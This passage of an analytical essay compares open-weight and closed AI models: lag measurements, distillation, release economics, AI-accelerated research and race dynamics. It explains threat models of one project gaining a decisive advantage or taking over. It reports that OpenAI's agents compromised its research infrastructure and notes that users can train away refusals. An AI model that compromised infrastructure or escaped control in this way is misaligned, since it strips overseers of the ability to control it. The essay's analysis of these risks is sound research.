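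The closed companies kept reading what others published. Epoch AI, which researches progress in AI, points out that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature and hire from universities. In the delay model, they are free riders with a short copying delay and a long leak delay.

Suppose the leading company makes 60 useful advances a year and open developers together make 40. The company needs a month to use an open idea, while the open developers need six months to work out one of the company's secrets. At any time, the company has about 3 open ideas it can't yet use, and the open developers lack 30 of the company's. They therefore trail by about 27 ideas, or a little over three months of the two sides' combined progress. If they made 60 advances a year, they would still trail by two and a half months. To catch up, they would need to make six times as many advances as the company,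 because the company's lead on each secret lasts six times as long as their lead on each open idea.

### Finished models as gifts

An open-weight release contains a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with suitable machines can then run the model privately and train it further. Most developers withhold the training data, much of the training code and the record of failed experiments, so others can't learn from the release how to build the next model.

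A few projects share nearly everything. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code behind its Olmo models as well as the parameters. Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text. But Olmo 3 is small, and the strongest open-weight models come from companies that share less.

Volunteers can't easily replace those companies. They can't repair a language model one parameter at a time, the way one of them might repair a Linux function in an evening, because no single parameter does anything recognisable. Training also needs thousands of chips working together for weeks. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, took about 5.8 trillion trillion operations. A home computer doing 100 trillion operations a second would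 need about 1,800 years. Benkler observed of innovation in general that work needing large, concentrated capital has stayed inside companies.

Volunteers publish thousands of further-trained versions of open models, but nobody has a reliable way to combine a thousand of them into one much better model, as Linux developers do with patches. The commons therefore depends on a few companies that keep giving models away. They can't take back what they have released, but if they stop, their last free language models will be out of date within months, unlike the last free version of Redis, which was a good starting point for a fork that could last for years.

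### Measuring the gap

Most estimates of how far open models lag closed ones take an open model's test score and find when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI did this in October 2025 with an index that combines many tests into one score, and Edwards and Emberson (2026) updated the result in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, looks only at hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further results on hacking and on furniture assembly. The newest figures, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), use an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

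| Date | Ability tested | Source | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General | Edwards and Emberson | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| 4 November 2026 | General | Raschka | 64 days |
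| 3 December 2026 | General | Raschka | 93 days |

The last two rows describe the same open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its lag grew by 29 days because 29 days passed without a better open model. Measuring the lag on release day therefore makes open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are. If a new open model arrived every three months and was 64 days behind at release, the lag would grow from 64 days to about 155 just before the next release, and average about 110.

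Dborin used the same backward-looking method in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* to predict the date an open model would reach the frontier. Raschka's figure on that date was 93 days.

The choice of tests can matter even more than the date. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it was 71 days behind on Raschka's scale, level with the best closed model of mid-May, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four other tests and found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, seven months after GPT-4o. Both calculations could be right, because a model can catch up in one skill long before another.

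A single study of hacking found the same pattern. AISI compared GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as models released four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI has fewer of these long exercises and treats them as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it doesn't know enough about hacking or because it can't keep a long plan going.

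AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have narrowed the gap in hacking while falling slightly further behind in Epoch's general index. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

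### Tests that models have practised for

In the first half of 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind the closed frontier on nine tests with public questions. On eight tests whose questions outsiders can't download, they were 8 to 10 months behind. On both groups of tests, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and grew after that.

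Developers can train a model on public test questions or close imitations of them, and some do so by accident because the questions circulate on the web. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that Chinese open-weight companies concentrate slightly more on test scores than American closed ones, because good scores attract investors and users. The gap may look larger on private tests partly because testers, to keep their questions secret, often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly.

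Amazon supplied a good comparison when it released its open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It ran Ergo and rival models on public tests and on tasks from Amazon's businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training (Amazon, 2026). The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed on its first try.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
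|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public programming test (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Amazon's private programming tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Amazon's private, very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 60.1 | 44.9 |
| Public science test (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

Both open models beat both closed ones on the public programming test but fall far behind on the private tasks. Ergo's scores on the private tasks may overstate its ability, since its developers know what work at Amazon looks like, but that can't explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by 27 points. The open models also do badly on the science test in the last row, even though it is public. Practice probably explains some of the difference between the rows, and task difficulty some of the rest. Lambert expects open models to keep pace on well-established tests but to do worse when a user constantly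 brings them new problems.

### What the closed companies have not released

All these comparisons measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available to outsiders. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company tests and uses a model for three months before selling it, a measured lag of 93 days means a real lag of about six months. Those three months matter most if the company is using the model to speed up its own research.

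Open developers have unreleased models too. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the parameters by 4 November. Twelve of the 64 days were therefore a delay that Moonshot chose. Those days belong in a comparison of what the commons has, but not in a comparison of what the developers can do.

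Nobody outside the companies can measure the hidden part of the gap, which can grow or shrink without affecting the published figures. If a closed company starts holding its models back for longer, its lead will seem to shrink even though it may be growing.

### Keeping up on a tenth of the compute

The gap between open and closed models is surprisingly small given the difference in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5 took about eleven times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with GPT-5's 150. Mertens and colleagues found that compute matters most for the best models, so something must be making up for the shortage of compute.

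In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considered three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up with them: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. A method helps the smaller developer catch up only if that developer benefits more than the leaders do. If both become twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

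DeepSeek is the best example of a smaller developer inventing new methods. It found a way to cut the memory a model needs while it runs, and a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, that needs less compute. A developer with little compute has a strong reason to look for such savings. It can also take risks, since a failed experiment on a small training run wastes less than one on a huge run. But testing ideas takes compute as well, and AI companies use more of it on experiments than on training the models they release. Some methods, including the transformer, also save more compute at larger scale, which helps the leaders most. The leaders also pay better. Epoch puts the salary of a junior researcher at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. For these reasons, Epoch doubts that the smaller developers will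 invent faster than the leaders.

Developers can copy a leader quickly once it has shown that something works. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. They had to work out the method themselves and then wait for a new training run to finish. The leaders could copy from them in the meantime, which is especially easy when the smaller developer publishes its models and methods. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have to do research despite copying.

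The third way is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This helps only the side that is behind. DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher and smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family as students. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a hard mathematics test. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%, so a much smaller model can't learn everything the teacher can do. Epoch guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation gives several times as much ability for the same compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

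An invented example shows how the three differ. The numbers stand for compute, adjusted for how well each side uses it.

| | Closed company | Open developer |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 10 |
| The open developer distils the company's model | 100 | 40 |
| It invents a method that triples efficiency | 100 | 120 |
| The company reads about the method and adopts it | 300 | 120 |

Distillation can't take the open developer past 100, because there is no stronger model to learn from. Copying the company's methods has a similar limit. The developer can get ahead only by inventing a method of its own, and because it publishes that method, its lead lasts only until the company copies it. It could keep the method secret and release only the parameters, as a free rider would, but then other open developers couldn't build on the method. Catching up still helps a developer that wants to lead,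 because without distillation, an invention that triples efficiency would have taken it only from 10 to 30.

The compute gap could also change. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. But Chinese developers can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, and China's own chip production may eventually catch up.

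### The dispute over distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) from Claude, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. In September 2026 three US security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

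The complaint resembles the one programmers made against Copilot. A company trained a model on freely available text and code and sold access to it, and now others are training on the model's output. One difference is that Anthropic's customers agreed to its terms before using Claude, whereas much of the web's text came with no agreement.

How much distillation contributes is less clear. Lambert thinks it helps Chinese companies score well on tests, but cutting it off would not determine who wins.

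Events in 2026 provided a rough test. DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese opinion column, recounts that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation after Moonshot's Kimi K3 impressed many people in the summer. Chinese companies then released little of note for more than two months, and sceptics concluded that they had lost their way of catching up. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowed the open models' deficit on one index from 12 points to 3, which the column takes as proof that the sceptics were wrong.

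Neither conclusion is secure. A two-month gap between large models is not unusual, and Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro partly on answers collected before the defences improved. If open models are still about three months behind in late 2027, despite another year of defences, it will be hard to argue that distillation kept them close.

Closed companies can protect their strongest models more reliably by keeping them to themselves or selling them only to selected customers. IBM's designers could publish the tables of DES without revealing why they had chosen them, but competitors can copy some of a language model's ability by training their own models on its answers. A company can end this distillation if it stops selling the answers, but it then loses the income from them.

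### Who releases their best model?

In July 2024 Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". In April 2026 the company released its next major model, Muse Spark, only through its own services. Six months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced that anyone could download the parameters of a version of Muse Spark, under a licence that limits commercial use. By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

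Alibaba has also gone back and forth. It kept its flagship Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. In August 2026, Qwen3.8-Max became the first of these flagships with downloadable parameters, according to the Korean forum post *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Its successor, Qwen4-Max, is closed again, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, November 2026), and Alibaba has promised to release only smaller models of the new generation.

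A company with a better model to sell often gives away its second-best one. OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. The open-weight model scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot is the important exception, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was the company's best model when it released the weights.

The economic model *Open Sourcing GPTs* predicted roughly this pattern, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose that once a model is open, other companies that run it on their own machines take 70% of the sales. A little-known developer would earn $50 million from a closed model. Opening the model increases its use fivefold, because customers can adapt it and needn't depend on a single supplier, so the developer earns 5 × $50 million × 0.3 = $75 million. The market leader would earn $1 billion from a closed model. Most customers already know its model,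 so opening it increases use by only half, and the leader's income falls to 1.5 × $1 billion × 0.3 = $450 million.

The 70% figure is invented, but developers of open models do face this kind of competition. Seven other companies were already selling access to Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it. Elastic complained that Amazon did the same with its software. Amazon is now giving away a model of its own, Ergo, and can afford to because customers may well rent Amazon's machines to run it. A developer with nothing else to sell depends on its share of the sales of access to its model.

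Lambert therefore thinks the supply of open models depends entirely on economics. Plenty of companies and governments want them, but demand doesn't pay for a training run unless somebody can turn it into revenue. In mid-2026, he expected Chinese open-weight developers to run short of money first, perhaps before the end of the year, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. In early December, Moonshot was still releasing its best work. Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max fits his argument, but it is weak evidence of a shortage of money, since Alibaba is rich and may simply have seen a chance to earn more.

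Lambert also sees closed companies' access to users as an advantage they can't easily lose. Models now learn much of what makes them useful in an office by attempting real tasks and getting feedback, and the companies with the most users see the most tasks. A developer that gives its model away may never find out how people use it. A user who finds a bug in open software can send in a fix, but when a firm runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer usually gets nothing back, not even a record of what went wrong.

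### Cheap enough to use

Open models can be useful without leading. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. At advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In the other comparison, the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Someone who needs to sort a million invoices will choose the cheapest model that sorts them correctly, and Lambert expects open models to take a growing share of such repetitive work. He thinks closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

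Nobody knows what share of overall use goes to open models and what share to closed ones. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, are Chinese. But Epoch AI warns that most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter, so OpenRouter's figures overstate the open models' share. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own computers appears in no count, and Apache was hard to value for the same reason. It is clearer that users concentrate on a few of the open models. Interconnects counts about four serious providers of closed models and describes a far more crowded open market in which most releases find few users.

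### Paying for the next one

If a business can't recover the cost of an open model, a government or a group of users might pay for it instead. Suppose that training one costs $100 million and that a thousand firms would each gain $300,000 from it. Together they would gain $300 million, but none would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for the others to pay. A two-day software repair may go undone for the same reason. Lambert expects new ways of funding open models to emerge as governments and companies realise how much they depend on a few suppliers.

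AI models go out of date quickly. Scientists still use protein structures that others deposited decades ago, so money spent on the Protein Data Bank continues to benefit research, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind the frontier a month after its release. To keep an up-to-date model in the commons, a public funder would have to pay for a new one every few months, with compute costs rising each time. It would still start each round without the closed companies' latest methods.

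Public money might achieve more if it were spent on what most open-weight releases leave out: good training data, working training code and an honest record of failed experiments. These would help every open developer at once and remain useful for longer than a single model. They would also help the closed companies, probably within weeks, so this funding could make open models much better without bringing them any closer to the frontier.

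## What changes when capability brings power

Linux has had far fewer desktop users than Windows for three decades, and little harm has come of it. A software project that falls behind can keep going, wait for its rivals' secrets to come out, and perhaps catch up. An open AI project may not get that chance if its rival can use a lead to get further ahead or to decide what everyone else may do.

The success of open projects in software may not carry over to advanced AI. An open project could lose because whoever has the best model can use it to build the next one faster, companies may keep their most powerful results secret, and a short lead may be enough to dominate everyone else. An open project's success could also be dangerous, because it would arm attackers and leave nobody time to be careful.

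### When the best model helps build the next

Google's private changes to Linux made its data centres run better, but they didn't write any code. A private AI model can.

OpenAI has estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better suited to the agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

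OpenAI's staff evidently find the agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The researchers interviewed still complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

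Finishing more tasks doesn't necessarily mean making faster progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure progress itself and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models, and nobody ran a controlled experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

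Even a doubling would matter in the delay model. The table uses the same delays as the earlier example, three months for copying and a year for secrets, and changes only how many ideas each side produces.

| Commons' ideas a year | Defector's ideas a year | Commons' lead in ideas | Commons' lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 15 days |
| 100 | 38 (1.9 times as many) | −13 | −5 weeks |
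| 100 | 200 (ten times as many) | −175 | −7 months |
| 300 | 200 | −125 | −3 months |
| 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 15 days |

A defector that becomes ten times as productive is seven months ahead if the commons's productivity stays the same. But the commons can also use AI models, including open-weight ones and older closed ones sold to anyone. If these models also make the commons ten times as productive, it regains its 15-day lead. The outcome depends mainly on how much more useful the newest private model is for research than a model outsiders can already use.

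A chart shows that OpenAI's daily spending on AI per researcher stayed at about $150 into July 2026 and reached roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a single new model roughly quadrupled how much AI the researchers used. That doesn't necessarily mean they did four times as much research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company's experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available compute also grew so much that the agents' contribution is hard to isolate.

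Compute may also limit how much agents can speed up research. Suppose a project takes five weeks of thinking and programming and five weeks of waiting for experiments to run. Agents that do the first part ten times as fast shorten the project from ten weeks to five and a half, so it goes less than twice as fast. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain the acceleration so far. A shortage of compute would also hardly favour the commons, since the leading closed companies have far more of it.

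A proposal on Willison's weblog would reverse the advantage. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. In the table, that would raise the commons' output and leave the defector's unchanged. But the leader would have to give up its most valuable tool, and someone would have to check that it had.

### Results that stay secret

A restaurant can make money from a secret dough recipe only by serving the bread, and other bakers can get clues to the recipe from every loaf. But an AI company can use a discovery without selling anything that contains it, and some discoveries are dangerous to publish.

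The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography are the clearest example so far. Researchers at the two companies found them separately while testing unreleased models, according to a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld even the exact dates of the discoveries. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat to the public.

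Few people would want the companies to have published an attack before anyone could defend against it. This is a problem for an open commons, whose members normally expect each other to publish everything, because a responsible member would have withheld the attack, much as a defector would.

Companies also keep secrets for ordinary commercial reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". An open project can therefore learn from the report that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but not how to achieve the same speedup.

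Both companies still publish a good deal. Anthropic released papers on another branch of cryptography, and in October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. They withhold the results that would most help a rival or an attacker.

The usual answer is that secrets don't last. This one seems to have lasted months at most before a second company found something similar, whereas GCHQ's secrets about public-key encryption lasted years. The two companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Their announcement may also shorten the time before others find it, because others now know there is something to find.

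But rediscovery helps the commons only if the rediscoverer publishes. Von Hippel expected that somebody with little to lose would usually publish. But at least two companies and a government knew about these weaknesses, and each had a good reason to keep the details secret. So every leading company can learn a secret without it reaching the commons.

Secrets also leak when staff change jobs, but AI may make this less likely by reducing the number of people who know each secret. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 5% chance of taking it elsewhere within a year. If 50 people know it, the chance that it leaks that year is 92%. If agents do most of the work and only five people know it, the chance is 23%. A company that relies on agents will also have more discoveries to hide.

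### How short a lead could be decisive?

A lead of a few months rarely lets one software company destroy the others. Whether it could do so in AI depends on how much power the lead brings.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) estimates that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. He starts from military history since the Industrial Revolution. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were soon obsolete themselves. Kokotajlo thinks that Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. He puts the difference at about 400 points on the chess rating scale, which gives the stronger side roughly a 90% chance of winning.

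A power that was 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world, but none ever was, because several great powers advanced together and kept each other in check. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of progress would take 0.3 to 3 years, and technology projects quite often have leads of that length.

Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage this way. He later retracted the part of the argument about how a leader pulls away but stood by the estimate of how long a lead would have to be.

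The advantage a lead gives depends on how much progress speeds up. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones. For an eight-month lead to equal 30 years of industrial progress, the world would have to be moving 45 times as fast as it did then, or 90 times as fast for a four-month lead. METR's figure of 1.9 compares one company's models with their own earlier rate of improvement, so we can't use it to judge whether the world is anywhere near these speeds.

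The historical comparison includes the tanks and aircraft of 1939 Germany as well as its knowledge. A company eight months ahead has better ideas and software, but to turn them into weapons or factories, it must still mine metal, build machines and get permission to use the land. If research speeds up 50-fold and construction only fivefold, the leader may lose its lead in ideas before it has built much with them. A short lead is likely to bring power through hacking first, because a program needs no factory.

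Although the Soviet Union had spies inside the American nuclear bomb project, it made its first bomb four years after the United States did. During those years the United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence and did not take over the world, though it had few bombs at first and may not have wanted to try.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate without fighting. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has asked whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. The idea applies Buterin's argument about size to countries. If AI systems do most of the work, a larger economy can pay for more of them and for more research, so it may grow faster than a smaller one.

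In the following example, each economy's growth rate doubles whenever its output doubles. The leader starts with an output of 100 and a growth rate of 10% a year, while everyone else together starts with an output of 80 and a growth rate of 8%.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| 5 | 200 | 133 | 60% |
| 8 | 500 | 222 | 69% |
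| 9 | 1,000 | 286 | 78% |

After nine years, everyone else is more than three times as rich but has lost half their share of the total. The change is so slow at first that other countries might not notice the danger until it is too late to respond.

The example assumes that growth keeps speeding up, which it can't do forever because land, energy and minerals run short. It also assumes that nobody else learns from the leader. If the others copied its methods quickly enough to match its growth rate, the shares would stay at 56% and 44%. The copying delay that decided the contest between a commons and a free rider therefore matters for whole economies too. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out drawings and expertise. Kokotajlo replies that an entire economy leaks much more than a single AI project does.

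### Can the followers combine?

Countries and companies that fall behind can work together. Suppose a leader produces 200 ideas a year, three followers produce 80 each, and every idea stays secret for a year. If the followers keep secrets from each other, the leader is 120 ideas ahead of each of them, or a little over three months. If they immediately share everything with each other, they have 240 ideas a year and lead by 40 ideas, or about a month.

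Kokotajlo considers this objection but doubts that a coalition would work in practice. Countries can combine their trade fairly easily because it consists of millions of separate deals, but AI research depends more on rare, clever people who talk face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would in effect be another project, so a single project could still end up dominating.

The first reply has become weaker since 2019. Agents now do a growing share of the research, and a coalition can run the same agents in several countries at once. The second reply is correct, but the dominant project's membership matters a good deal. A coalition of twenty countries would have to agree on what to do with its power, and any of them could object.

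Timing may be the harder problem. Followers will accept the sacrifices of combining only if they know they are falling behind, and a leader that withholds its best models gives them little evidence that they are. Bostrom distinguishes openness about capabilities from openness about code and science. A company that reported what its private models could do would give others time to respond without telling them how to build the models.

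### Releases that nobody can withdraw

A company that discovers somebody misusing its closed model can cancel the person's account. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the company can add safeguards or take it off the market. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't do any of these things. Users can also train the model further to remove any tendency to refuse harmful requests.

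Open models trail the frontier by six to seven months at hacking, which gives defenders time to prepare. If a company finds that its new closed model can break into a certain kind of system, defenders have about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. They would lose that time if an open project caught up with the frontier.

Open-source software has a related problem when its developers fix a security flaw. The fix is public, so attackers can see where the flaw was and target anyone who hasn't installed the new version. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a program, and each week 30% of those still running the old version update it. If attackers need four weeks to work out how to exploit the flaw, 240 hospitals are still vulnerable when they finish. If AI cuts that time to one day, 950 are still vulnerable. A project that does all its work in public can hardly hide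 the fix.

Defenders can use the same models. The program's developers could look for flaws before attackers do, and an agent could help each hospital test and install the update. If this raised the weekly rate of updating from 30% to 90%, about 720 hospitals would still be vulnerable after a day, but only 100 after a week. So AI helps attackers most in the first few days after a flaw becomes public, and defenders most before then.

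How well defence works also depends on the field. Once somebody fixes a program, everybody can copy the fix for free. Bostrom gives the opposite example of a harmful microorganism that is cheap to engineer and extremely expensive to protect against. If a thousand groups can make one, the good intentions of most of them don't help much.

### The case for open weights

Advocates of open weights think closed models are less secure than they look. In his 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued that foreign governments could probably steal American companies' closed models, because the files are small enough to carry out of the building. In that case, closing the models would keep them from universities, small companies and friendly countries, but not from the most capable adversaries. Zuckerberg also argued that if everybody has similar models, large institutions can hold off small groups of criminals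 because they can afford far more compute to run them.

The danger of an open release also depends on what an attacker could do without the model. If a web search or a cheap subscription gives the same help, the release adds little danger. By this standard, most open models released so far look fairly harmless, since better closed ones were usually on sale first. The argument gets weaker as open models approach the best closed ones, and as companies that sell closed models get better at noticing and blocking misuse.

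The strongest argument for open weights may be that nobody can take them back. Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis changed the terms of software that other companies depended on, but those users could respond because they had a copy. A hospital or a small country that relies on a closed model has no copy. The owner can raise the price, weaken the service or cut it off, and the owner's government can order the owner to do so. If AI does much of a country's work, whoever can switch it off has a great deal of power over that country. An open model limits that power even if it is several months behind closed ones, as long as it is good enough to run the hospital.

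The same reasoning was part of the original case for OpenAI. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of its founders, who thought the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could have superhuman power over the rest.

Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group captures the future, but doubts that many AI systems would keep each other under control. Competition among humans did nothing to protect the other human-like species that once lived alongside them. Systems built from the same open code might also share a fault. If three independently designed systems each have a 10% chance of failing in some dangerous situation, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%, compared with 10% if they are copies of one model.

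Both sides therefore describe a plausible catastrophe. Critics fear that many people will be able to do something terrible, while advocates fear that a few people will be able to do whatever they like. A model that trails the frontier by half a year addresses both fears fairly well, since defenders have had some warning and nobody depends entirely on the leader, but this compromise requires the open project to stay behind.

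### No time to be careful

Bostrom worries most about openness in the last stage before someone builds AI that far surpasses people. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their compute and data, so more of them will be close to the front. None of them can then slow down without falling behind.

Suppose a developer has a working system and needs another six months to design and test a way to control it. With a one-year lead, it can take that time, but with a one-month lead, it would fall behind somebody else, perhaps somebody less careful. Similarly, if safeguards make the system slower, only a developer that is far ahead can accept a safe version that runs at a hundredth of the speed while it looks for something better.

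More competitors also make it more likely that one of them is reckless. If each has a 10% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three competitors and 88% with twenty.

Companies do sometimes accept a delay. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes how OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July 2026, after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Some training on its latest models then stayed paused for two weeks, which is still much shorter than six months. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. He would have less need to ask for rules that bind everyone if he believed that OpenAI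 could safely slow down alone.

Open models probably add little to this pressure now. They are months behind closed models, so if OpenAI pauses, it has to worry about other closed companies. If open models caught up, a company that paused would have to compete with everyone who had enough compute to continue from the published model.

AI that does its own research makes the problem worse in another way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that systems that can fully build their successors might increase the risk that people lose control of them. Checking such a system carefully would be especially worthwhile, but a project would give up more progress for each month of checking than it does now.

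### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

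For each team, a disaster is worth 0, winning safely is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins safely if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The results depend on what the teams know. If *n* teams have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and *m*, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose a safety level of *m* / (*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), again up to 1. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leading team chooses its margin over the second team divided by *e*. Any more caution would tempt the second team to cut its own safety and overtake.

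The table shows the chance of disaster in some examples. In the first row, *e* is 0.5 and *m* is 1. An *m* of 1 means that the greatest possible difference in capability is worth as much as giving up all safety.

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, half the spread in capability | 50% | 78% | 67% |
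| Two teams, half the spread and half the enmity | 0% | 73% | 42% |

In the model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and when their capabilities are closer together. Open code would probably increase the number of teams and narrow the differences in capability, so the model supports Bostrom's worry.

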